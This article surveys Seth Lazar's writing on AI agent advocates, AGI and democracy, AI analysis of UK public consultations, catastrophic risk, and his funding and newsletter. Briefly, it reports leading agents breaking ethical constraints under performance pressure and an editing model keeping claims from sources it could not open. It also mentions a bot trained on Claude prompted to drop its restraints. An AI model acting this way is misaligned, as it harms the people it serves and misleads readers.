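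Suppose a traveller asks an agent to find a hotel. A platform agent could favour hotels that pay its owner a commission, and the traveller would never learn which ones it had left out. An agent advocate could search every site and deal directly with the hotel's own agent. Today's targeted advertising changes the behaviour of only a small fraction of the people who see it, but an agent that knows its user as well as a close friend does could find the argument most likely to persuade her. Switching agents would also be hard, because a new one would have to learn about her from scratch.

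Such agents would increase the degree, scope and concentration of the companies' power, which are the three measures in Lazar's academic work. To prevent this, Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund open models and affordable computing, and regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents. They also propose shared technical standards, credentials that link each agent to someone accountable for it, and clearinghouses that check agents' transactions for fraud and collusion.

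Dots and Muse bear out the prediction about who would build these agents first. Finding out whether they favour their owners' interests at their users' expense would require testing what they recommend and buy. The three authors also concede that many people will prefer a platform's agent because it is convenient, and that a company selling agent advocates could later stop putting its users first, for the same commercial reasons as a platform.

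A more serious objection is that a loyal agent could harm people other than its user. An agent perfectly loyal to a landlord might help him deceive tenants, and one loyal to a thief would help him steal. Lazar had made this point on Imbue's podcast, where he warned that agents might do things for people that those people are not allowed to do themselves. He added that much of human morality exists because people cannot communicate instantly and with complete openness, so agents that can do so might need different rules.

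The authors accept that agent advocates may embolden malicious users, but reply that, with proper safeguards, the advocates would be a "pareto improvement" on the default, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose. Anyone defrauded because a platform was no longer there to stop it would lose, so the claim holds only if the safeguards are almost perfect. The safeguards also bring back some central control, because a clearinghouse that can refuse an agent's transactions has power over the agent's user. The authors doubt that clearinghouses would become new platforms, since each would perform only one function, but a clearinghouse with one function can still have a platform's power if nobody can trade without it.

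Still, the objection counts against unlimited loyalty more than against user control. The paper's model of a representative is a lawyer, who works for the client but may not lie to the court. An agent could likewise take its user's side in a negotiation but refuse to forge a document. Someone would have to write and enforce those limits, and Lazar's earlier work on legitimacy gives good reasons not to leave that to the company that sells the agent.

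### The first AI agent millionaire

Before that paper appeared, Lazar had already seen an odd early example of an AI agent in the economy. *The Rise and Fall (and Rise Again) of the First AI Agent Millionaire* (Lazar, 2024) tells the story of Terminal of Truths, a language model that posted on X. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, had further trained an open model on his conversations with a version of Claude that he had prompted to respond without its usual restraints. The bot promoted a joke religion named after an obscene internet image, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent it about $50,000 in Bitcoin.

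In October 2024 an unknown person created a cryptocurrency, $GOAT, in honour of the religion. An X user invited the bot to post the address of a digital wallet, and the wallet ended up with about 1.93 million tokens. When the price reached $0.52, they were worth a million dollars, and BeInCrypto's *The AI Behind GOAT Meme Coin is Now a Crypto Millionaire* (2024) reported this on 20 October. The price plunged when someone took a spelling mistake as proof that a human was writing the posts, and then rose to $0.85.

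People did more of the work behind Truth Terminal than the headlines implied. Ayrey filtered out racist posts, chose which messages the bot would answer, and handled its money. Traders created the token, as Stein also noted in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The bot had written some memorable posts, and human speculators and automated accounts did the trading.

Lazar acknowledged this, but his argument did not depend on the bot being independent. He argued that people designed markets and laws for agents with human strengths and weaknesses. The bot behaved more like an internet prankster than the coldly rational trader economists might have expected, and its fortune grew out of unplanned exchanges with other bots. Lazar expected more capable agents to probe financial systems for loopholes and to cause sudden crashes like those that followed the arrival of high-frequency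 trading.

Lazar opposed a ban because regulators would struggle to tell agents from people and because agents could bring benefits. He preferred open research and small shocks that would reveal where institutions need strengthening. That is sensible as long as the shocks stay small and somebody investigates them, but a market full of similar agents might fail all at once. He also asked whether people should be able to sue an agent that has its own money. If so, the person who deployed it should remain liable too, or anyone could avoid the debts from a risky scheme by handing it to an agent with no money.

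### Should democracies allow AGI?

The week the Aeon essay began to circulate, Lazar published *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* in Tech Policy Press, an online magazine. He wrote it with Alex Pascal, who had worked on AI policy in the Biden White House. Lazar and Pascal (2024) asked whether the pursuit of AGI is "the kind of aim democracies should allow". Harvard's Ash Center, where Pascal was a fellow, reissued the essay as a policy brief, *AGI and Democracy*.

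The 2023 extinction essay had asked whether a democratic majority wanted such systems. In this one, Lazar and Pascal argued that the majority should decide, because AGI would transform everyone's life but only a few people at a few companies were choosing to build it. Some of those companies had invited the public to comment on how their models should behave. Lazar and Pascal welcomed these "democratic inputs" but distinguished them from democratic control, because a company that asks for comments still decides which questions to ask. If the public did want AGI, they argued, governments should oversee its development closely and fund a public alternative to the private laboratories.

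Their most original argument applies even to an AGI that does exactly what people ask. They define AGI as a system that would match or beat the median human at every cognitive task, and governing consists largely of such tasks. A city might first let the system schedule building inspections, then write the inspection rules, then decide which problems deserve money. Each step could improve results, but after enough of them the elected council would have nothing left to decide. Officials could keep a legal right to overrule the system but lose the habit of doing so. The authors cite decades of automation research, which they read as showing that people are poor supervisors of machines that usually work.

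This is more persuasive than Lazar and Pascal's claim that private development of AGI is "self-evidently undemocratic". Private companies have introduced many technologies that changed society, and few people think each one needed a vote first. AGI is different because it could take over the work of governing. The slide is not inevitable, though, because a legislature could reserve certain decisions for elected people and require officials to give their own reasons for them. Lazar and Pascal leave room for this when they write that democratic institutions may need rethinking.

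If the public voted against building AGI, enforcing that decision would raise practical problems that the essay barely addresses. The essay cites human cloning as a technology that societies chose to stop, but cloning offered governments little military or economic advantage, so they had less to fear from a rival that went ahead. A ban would also need a definition that a court could apply, and the essay itself compares defining AGI to "pinning jello to a wall". Lazar told Imbue the following month that politicians, driven partly by fear of extinction, had hurried to regulate systems they did not understand well, and he worried that hasty rules might prevent power from spreading more widely. He could consistently want the public to decide whether to build AGI and distrust rushed rules for today's models, but a ban on AGI would have to begin with rules for the models that might lead to it.

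### Using AI to read public consultations

Governments had meanwhile begun to use language models for some of their own work. In February 2024 the British government said it would test AI tools for analysing responses to public consultations (Garrod, Arlington and Odubanjo, 2024, *AI Tools Could Enhance UK Gov't Public Services Strategy*). Lazar examined the idea in the Guardian that April, asking whether people could trust AI to "channel the public's voice for ministers". MINT Lab posted a short notice of the article.

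Unlike in an opinion poll, people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the number who make a point is weak evidence of what the whole public thinks. One engineer who spots a flaw in a proposed safety rule may be more useful than a thousand people who repeat a slogan. A summary can report the common themes accurately and still omit the engineer's point.

The government later built a tool called Consult. It suggests a list of themes, officials edit the list, and a language model assigns each response to one or more themes. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. The same announcement says Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups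 almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favours Consult because it had two chances to match. On a standard measure of overlap from 0 to 1, Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

The largest test has a similar weakness. For Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses about disability benefits. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, while two reviewers working separately chose the same themes for 65%. The evaluators concluded that reviewers agreed with Consult more than with one another. But every reviewer started from Consult's answer and corrected it, so one person's corrections separate a reviewer from Consult, while two people's corrections separate two reviewers. If each reviewer independently changed a quarter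 of the answers, both would leave the same answer alone only 56% of the time, so a result like this was likely from the start.

An earlier, smaller test used a senior official's answers as the standard. Consult matched the official's themes 62% of the time, and two human advisers matched them 70% to 73% of the time, according to DSIT's *Consult*, a description of the tool by the science and technology department. The measure gave no credit for partly correct answers, and the tool has probably improved since. Together, the tests suggest that Consult is good enough for a first sorting of common themes.

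They are less reassuring about the engineer. In the benefits evaluation, reviewers found that 4.5% of responses in the main phase, or about 3,200, made a substantive point that fitted none of the listed themes. When the evaluators checked whether the tool had changed the ranking of themes, they left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. Officials can still read individual responses, but they need a reason to look. On the water review, staff also read stakeholders' responses in detail. If staff read what organised groups write but see most of the public's responses only as themes, the tool may widen a gap in influence that consultations are supposed to narrow.

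According to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*, Consult had supported 38 live consultations in ten departments by 2026, and the government planned to offer it to every central department from 2027, subject to further testing. The Department for Transport has developed a separate tool with the Alan Turing Institute.

In late 2024, Lazar set out his broader view in *Can LLMs Advance Democratic Values?* (Lazar and Manuali 2024), written with Lorenzo Manuali, a philosopher at the University of Michigan. They considered models that summarise opinions, combine them, and predict how people would vote. They thought such tools could strengthen informal public debate but should stay out of formal democratic decisions. In their view, some parts of democracy matter for more than their results, and a machine that takes them over destroys part of their value even if its output is accurate.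 Reading what citizens write may be one of those parts. A summary serves democracy if it helps an official find the letters worth reading, but not if she uses it to avoid reading any.

The British government's use of language models has already moved closer to formal decisions. Officials told the New Statesman (2026) that an act of parliament contained text from a language model, and that they had chosen not to publicise this. Members of parliament still voted on the act, so a machine did not make the law, but the secrecy is hard to defend. Savings from automation may not lead to more consultation. DSIT had hoped that cheaper analysis would let departments consult more often, but in 2026 ministers set out to cut consultation requirements they considered disproportionate. Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Government Departments*, told parliament that officials were using language models to find every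 legal duty to consult.

### Agents and weakened democracies

In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, consider how agents would affect democratic institutions already in decline. Just over a quarter of humanity now lives in an electoral or liberal democracy, down from almost half in 2016. Lazar and Cuéllar observe that computing has always helped citizens inform themselves and organise while also giving governments better means of control, and they expect agents to do both.

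Lazar and Cuéllar recommend designing "agents for democracy" that support democratic institutions, but they warn against relying on such agents. They consider it more urgent to rebuild the institutions so that they can withstand whatever effects agents have. This order of priorities is sensible, because the same agent can help or harm depending on the institutions around it. An agent that helps a tenant understand a planning proposal and write her first objection to the council could also help a developer send 5,000 supportive letters from invented residents. If the council used a tool that ranks themes by how often they appear, the developer's points would rise to the top unless officials could check who was writing.

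## Catastrophic risk and AGI in his talks and commentary, 2024 to 2026

In 2023 Lazar and colleagues denied that preventing extinction from AI was a global priority. By 2026 one of his slides read "AGI might kill us all". His position changed in stages, starting with a lecture he gave at least five times in 2024, in Mainz, Canberra, Indiana, Hong Kong and Rio de Janeiro.

### The 2024 lecture

In *What, if Anything, Should We Do, Now, About Catastrophic AI Risk?*, Lazar (2024) began by noting how odd it was that presidents, scientists and industry leaders were warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic while at least five of the world's seven most valuable companies were trying to build AGI, the technology many people feared. He proposed separating the risks of existing systems and their gradual improvements from risks that depend on a major scientific breakthrough, and dealing with existing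 systems first.

Lazar focused on existing systems because people have to understand a technology before they can make it safer without imposing unreasonable burdens. He did not claim that these systems posed the bigger risks. Researchers can already measure how well models find flaws in software, for example, so they can test a defence against an agent that breaks into computer networks and see what burdens it imposes. They cannot run that test on a machine that depends on a discovery no one has made, and a rule broad enough to be sure of covering it would probably also restrict a lot of harmless software. For these more distant dangers, Lazar recommended resilient institutions and research communities that could change direction as knowledge grew.

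Higher Education Whisperer's *Catastrophic Risks in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a blog post based on an audience member's notes from the Canberra talk, reports that Lazar considered catastrophes such as new chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks feasible, and that he was already worried about the use of complex computer systems to choose targets in Gaza. He thought regulation could address current and catastrophic risks together. When the blogger asked about the Australian government's trial of Microsoft Copilot in 50 agencies, Lazar suggested a chief AI officer to oversee it and funding for an AI safety institute. He also said AI could improve human welfare more efficiently than manual systems do. The blogger objected that the poor go without because people with resources have decided they should, and that an efficient system would help those people enforce their decision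 better.

Two other philosophers spoke that day, and their abstracts appear in MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini reassessed the argument that advanced AI would seek power and still found cause for serious concern. David Thorstad argued that the idea of AI rapidly improving itself far beyond human intelligence rests on poorly supported assumptions about growth. Lazar's advice did not depend on either of them being right.

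Some precautions, such as protecting a model's files from theft and creating a legal power to halt a dangerous training run, are worth taking even against a system nobody understands yet. It is harder to decide in advance which abilities need a breakthrough. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a "reasoning model" that works through a problem at length before answering. Lazar later wrote that until such models arrived, one could plausibly have thought language models had a ceiling, because earlier ones used the same amount of computation on every word and could not easily go back and correct a mistake. It is debatable whether o1 was a gradual improvement or a breakthrough, and a policy that depends on the difference requires an answer before the advance happens.

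### How far ahead to look

The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* in April 2025, when he had been forecasting the effects of AI agents for two years. Anticipatory ethics means identifying a technology's moral problems early enough to change its design. The essay answers four common complaints about this approach.

Some critics complain that taking future AI seriously advertises the companies' products. Lazar replied that conditional forecasts, about what would follow if systems gained a certain ability, cannot plausibly add to the hype. That holds for careful readers, but people tend to drop the "if" as a forecast spreads. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made this point about nanotechnology in 2007. Lazar includes Nordmann's paper in his references but does not answer it directly.

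Lazar called the complaint that future risks draw attention away from present harms "wrong on every level". He argued that whether one cause takes attention from another is an empirical question, and that future risks may be morally more serious. The survey experiments by the Zurich political scientists, published the same year, mostly support him on the empirical point. But he had come close to making this complaint in the 2023 extinction essay. He still thought a narrow focus on extinction was a mistake, and wrote that if society neglects every lesser danger, extinction "might come as a blessed relief" to the survivors.

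Critics also say that such work treats technology's course as fixed and that its predictions are usually wrong. Lazar agreed that both faults are common. He thought much of the theory of extinction risk was deterministic, and he listed failed predictions about online echo chambers, targeted advertising and fake content in elections. He proposed looking for particular features of a system that make some harm or benefit more likely in a given setting, instead of predicting how everything will turn out. For example, agents released into an economy of dominant platforms will tend to concentrate power, but governments and designers can resist that tendency.

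The essay's main example of success concerns discrimination by algorithms. Lazar believed that the harm had been smaller than the research literature led people to fear, and he credited the researchers who warned about it early. He may be right, but the harm would also have been smaller than feared if the warnings had been a false alarm. To tell which explanation is correct, someone would have to compare organisations that acted on the warnings with similar ones that did not.

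Lazar limited speculation to what he called the "technological horizon", the possible futures that people can reasonably understand from what they know now about AI and society. Within it, he considered three futures for language model agents. They might stall because they were too unreliable, come to use a computer about as well as a competent person, or far surpass people. All three extend existing technology, so ethicists can work out the consequences of each without knowing which will happen.

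He suspected that "transformative AI", which would have unprecedented abilities and rapidly change almost every part of society, also lies within the horizon. He saw a real chance that it would arrive within a decade, built by today's leading companies on designs similar to today's, in a world still "comparatively stable".

Similar designs support his argument less than he suggests. He compares the likely resemblance to the one between GPT-2, a 2019 model, and R1, DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model. Someone who knew GPT-2 thoroughly would have understood a lot about how R1 produces text, but would have had little idea that it could solve competition mathematics or how that would affect the market for software.

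Agents are also improving so quickly that an analysis that takes a year to write and publish may describe agents that are already out of date. In April 2025 Lazar still thought that agents might stall for years. In early 2026 he wrote in *Coding Agents for Philosophers, New Journal, Weekly Updates*, a MINT Lab newsletter post, that agents able to do a significant share of what people do with a computer were already feasible, and that a project that one model failed at would suddenly work with the next.

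Lazar's assumption about society has held up worst, by his own account. The MINT Lab home page now describes the institutions that have protected freedom and equality for 250 years as "in freefall". The essay concludes that ethical work on transformative AI is feasible and urgent if such AI resembles today's systems and the rest of the world still looks roughly as it does now, and is neither feasible nor urgent otherwise. Anyone who believes democratic institutions are collapsing has reason to doubt the second condition. The essay's method still works well for agents a year or two away, provided authors state which abilities and institutions they assume and revisit the analysis when those change.

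### The AGI reckoning

In his 2026 slides *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, Lazar told his audience not to dismiss the possibility that AGI will kill everyone just because it sounds like science fiction: "We are living in sci-fi". He also thought that by the end of the 2030s people might be unable to use networked computers, or AI-enabled authoritarianism might dominate the world. But he allowed that AI might be the best hope of escaping the crises liberal democracies already face.

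He wrote that, as a matter of governance, preventing extinction is "totally feasible; likely to be stuffed up", because it depends mostly on implementation and political will. He did not specify in the slides which measures would be enough. On another slide, he wrote that a safe superintelligence must reliably understand and follow the moral reasons that apply to it, which present systems do not. Together, these claims imply that governments would have to stop companies from building superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. That is feasible in the sense of being physically possible, but the difficulties of defining and enforcing such a ban had already come up in the essay on democracy and AGI.

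Lazar thought "behavioural AGI", meaning AGI defined by what a system can do, was "very close", since the best agents could already do a significant share of computer-based work, though they were weak mainly in memory and creativity. He thought AI could already contribute to many sciences within their existing frameworks, and he would not bet against autonomous superintelligence, although it might need a different kind of system. In his early 2026 post for MINT Lab's newsletter, he had written that AGI was "a little way off still" but that the label doesn't matter, because an automated remote worker that never stops would have the same effect on the economy and politics under any name.

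Agents in early 2026 were also poor at judging the passage of time. An agent that looked up a share price in the morning should check it again before trading, but it doesn't need to recheck the radius of the Earth. The same newsletter covered a test by Yize Cheng and colleagues of whether models make this distinction as people do. Across more than 1,800 conversations, no model scored above 65%, even when the conversations included timestamps. Targeted training improved the results significantly, so this problem may not last.

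Lazar distinguished moral analysis from moral behaviour. He claimed in the slides that a language model's analysis of any moral problem will be at least as good as a human expert's. But agents do not reliably act on norms they understand, their judgements on separate problems may not fit together, and a group of agents can fail even if each member is competent. One study covered in the newsletter supports the first worry. It found that leading agents broke ethical constraints 30% to 50% of the time under pressure to meet performance targets, and often recognised the misconduct when asked to judge it afterwards.

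The claim about expert analysis is too sweeping. In *Discerning What Matters*, Lazar and colleagues at his lab criticised existing tests for relying on ready-made scenarios and seldom checking whether a model notices that it needs more information, according to the summary on the CV published by MINT Lab. When the researchers hid the morally relevant facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than ordinary people. Newer models may do better, but noticing a moral problem is a large part of dealing with it. For example, a carer who can discuss neglect very well is of little use if she doesn't notice that a patient has stopped eating.

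### Is AI a normal technology?

In the slides, Lazar also disagrees with two of his former co-authors, Narayanan and Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight Institute published in the same month as his own essay, they argued that AI will change society in much the way electricity and the internet did. They expect major but slow change, because a new method has to become a product and organisations then have to rearrange their work around it, which takes longest. Factories needed decades to gain much from electric motors because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will therefore have time to notice problems and respond, so governments should make society more resilient and avoid restricting who may build AI, because restrictions would concentrate power.

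Lazar found it "not remotely plausible" to call AI intrinsically normal, because no other technology has come close to giving matter something like a mind. He then agreed that human and social factors will help determine its effects. Because Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about those effects, much of the disagreement is over the word "normal".

The main disagreement is about how quickly advances in AI reach users. In his 2025 essay, Lazar pointed out that frontier AI companies own or finance much of the software everyone else uses, and can release a new model to billions of people with an update. The research behind Google's search engine took about five years to reach hundreds of millions of users, but by 2010 Facebook could bring an advance in click prediction to 700 million people within months.

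Both sides have a point. OpenAI had 400 million users by early 2025, little more than two years after it released ChatGPT. But signing up for a chatbot is much quicker than reorganising an office around one, and Lazar himself wrote in the newsletter that "deployment and diffusion take time". In the slides, he argued that slow institutions will block many of AI's benefits without slowing its most serious risks, which is a better reply than his remark about mind and matter. A hospital may take three years to approve a diagnostic system, while a criminal gang can immediately start using an agent to attack hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is why they want resilience, but the hospital's defences must go through the same slow approvals.

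### Funding and disclosure

While his views were changing, Lazar's ties to AI safety funders and AI companies grew. His CV lists four grants in 2024, worth about $2.03 million in total:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $999,886 | Language model agents and society |
| Center for Security and Emerging Technology | $500,000 | A toolkit for sociotechnical AI safety |
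| Survival and Flourishing | $480,000 | Unrestricted support for the lab's safety work |
| OpenAI | $50,000 | A "moral conscience" for agents |

He also advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on which AI safety projects to support in 2024 and 2025, and reviewed for the UK's AI Safety Institute. In 2025, the year he moved to Johns Hopkins, he worked one day a week for six months as a visiting researcher at Google. According to his lab's news log, the post was at Google DeepMind.

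These facts are easy to find. The CV gives the sums, an older biography, MINT Lab's *Seth Lazar*, lists Google and OpenAI among his funders, and Carnegie Endowment's *Seth Lazar* mentions the DeepMind post. Individual pieces disclose less. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* credits Templeton and the Cosmos Institute, which supported the essay, but not OpenAI, whose products it discusses. The 2026 slides list no funders. Academic custom usually requires authors to name only the funders of the work itself. Commentary on the AI industry would be better with a line naming the author's other funders, which would be easy to add.

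OpenAI supplied only about 2.5% of the 2024 funding total, and nothing suggests that any funder changed Lazar's mind. Anyone can check the reasons he gives, such as the arrival of reasoning models and capable agents.

His grants are small compared with the money now going into technical alignment. Resolution, a nonprofit, wants to combine theory, experiments and automated research to give people good reason to be confident in a superintelligence before anyone trains it. Pirate Wires (2026) reported that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, committed $160 million to Resolution within weeks of its founding in June 2026. Lazar's CV lists no position at Resolution and no grant from it. In his 2024 lecture, he gave priority to risks that researchers could already study, whereas Resolution is counting on theory to advance faster than the technology. He is more favorable to that kind of work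 in his 2026 slides, where he calls technical alignment "very interesting".

### Newsletters and the place of philosophers

Lazar's personal site links to his accounts on X and Bluesky, but his longer commentary now appears in *Philosophy of Computing*, his lab's newsletter, which also publishes work by other lab members. In January 2026, Lorenzo Manuali criticised Anthropic's new constitution for its model Claude in the newsletter. He argued that the document leaves moral terms such as "wellbeing" and "fairness" too vague, does not explain how Claude should deliberate, and gives the public no say, although Anthropic had earlier experimented with public input.

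In the early 2026 post, Lazar urged philosophers who write about AI to try coding agents, which write and run software on a user's behalf. He wrote that philosophers who didn't use them would not know first-hand what the most advanced systems could do. His own first projects, the previous September, "had promise but stuttered", but within months he rarely hit obstacles. He built a working version of the attention guardian from his Aeon essay. His agents searched X, Bluesky, research papers and news feeds, and ranked the results by how well they matched a written description of the lab's interests. Lazar chose the stories, and an agent called Minty wrote them up.

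This grew into a daily digest, *Yesterday in AI*. On 14 July 2026 the lab added longer reports on the top ten stories and warned that there would "sometimes be errors". Lazar still chose the stories, agents running on two models wrote the reports, and a third model, Fable, edited them. Two weeks later, MINT Lab's *Yesterday in AI · 28 July 2026* (2026) credited the selection to "automated curation".

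The digest is unusually open about its methods. Each long report lists its sources and how the editing model checked them. In a July report on possible US restrictions on open models, the editing model could not open four of the ten sources but kept the claims that relied on them, and MINT Lab disclosed this under the article. Few newspapers would disclose this, but a good human editor would have called someone to check the claims or cut them. An attention guardian follows its own user's wishes, whereas the digest's subscribers get a selection based on the lab's interests. Because agents write the text, it is poor evidence of what Lazar thinks.

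Lazar is also executive editor of Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing, a new annual volume with its own conference in Washington, DC. His CV lists him as its editor from 2025. Weinberg (2026) announced the launch in October 2026 on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, and quoted Lazar as saying that philosophers "aren't as involved in the conversation as they should be". One of several reasons, according to Lazar, is that the subject has been at the edge of the discipline, apart from some work in logic and the philosophy of mind, partly because so many people in it have had to work alone. He thought meeting in person mattered more now that AI can produce "a superficially-plausible philosophy paper" in one attempt.

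A conference should help with the isolation, but it is less clear that it will bring philosophers into public debate. A specialist volume mainly reaches specialists, even if authors post free drafts online, as Lazar encourages them to. Some philosophers are already deeply involved from inside AI companies. Amanda Askell, who trained as a philosopher, shapes Claude's character at Anthropic, and Lazar has worked at Google. People in such jobs can influence a system directly, but they are less free to criticise their employer in public.
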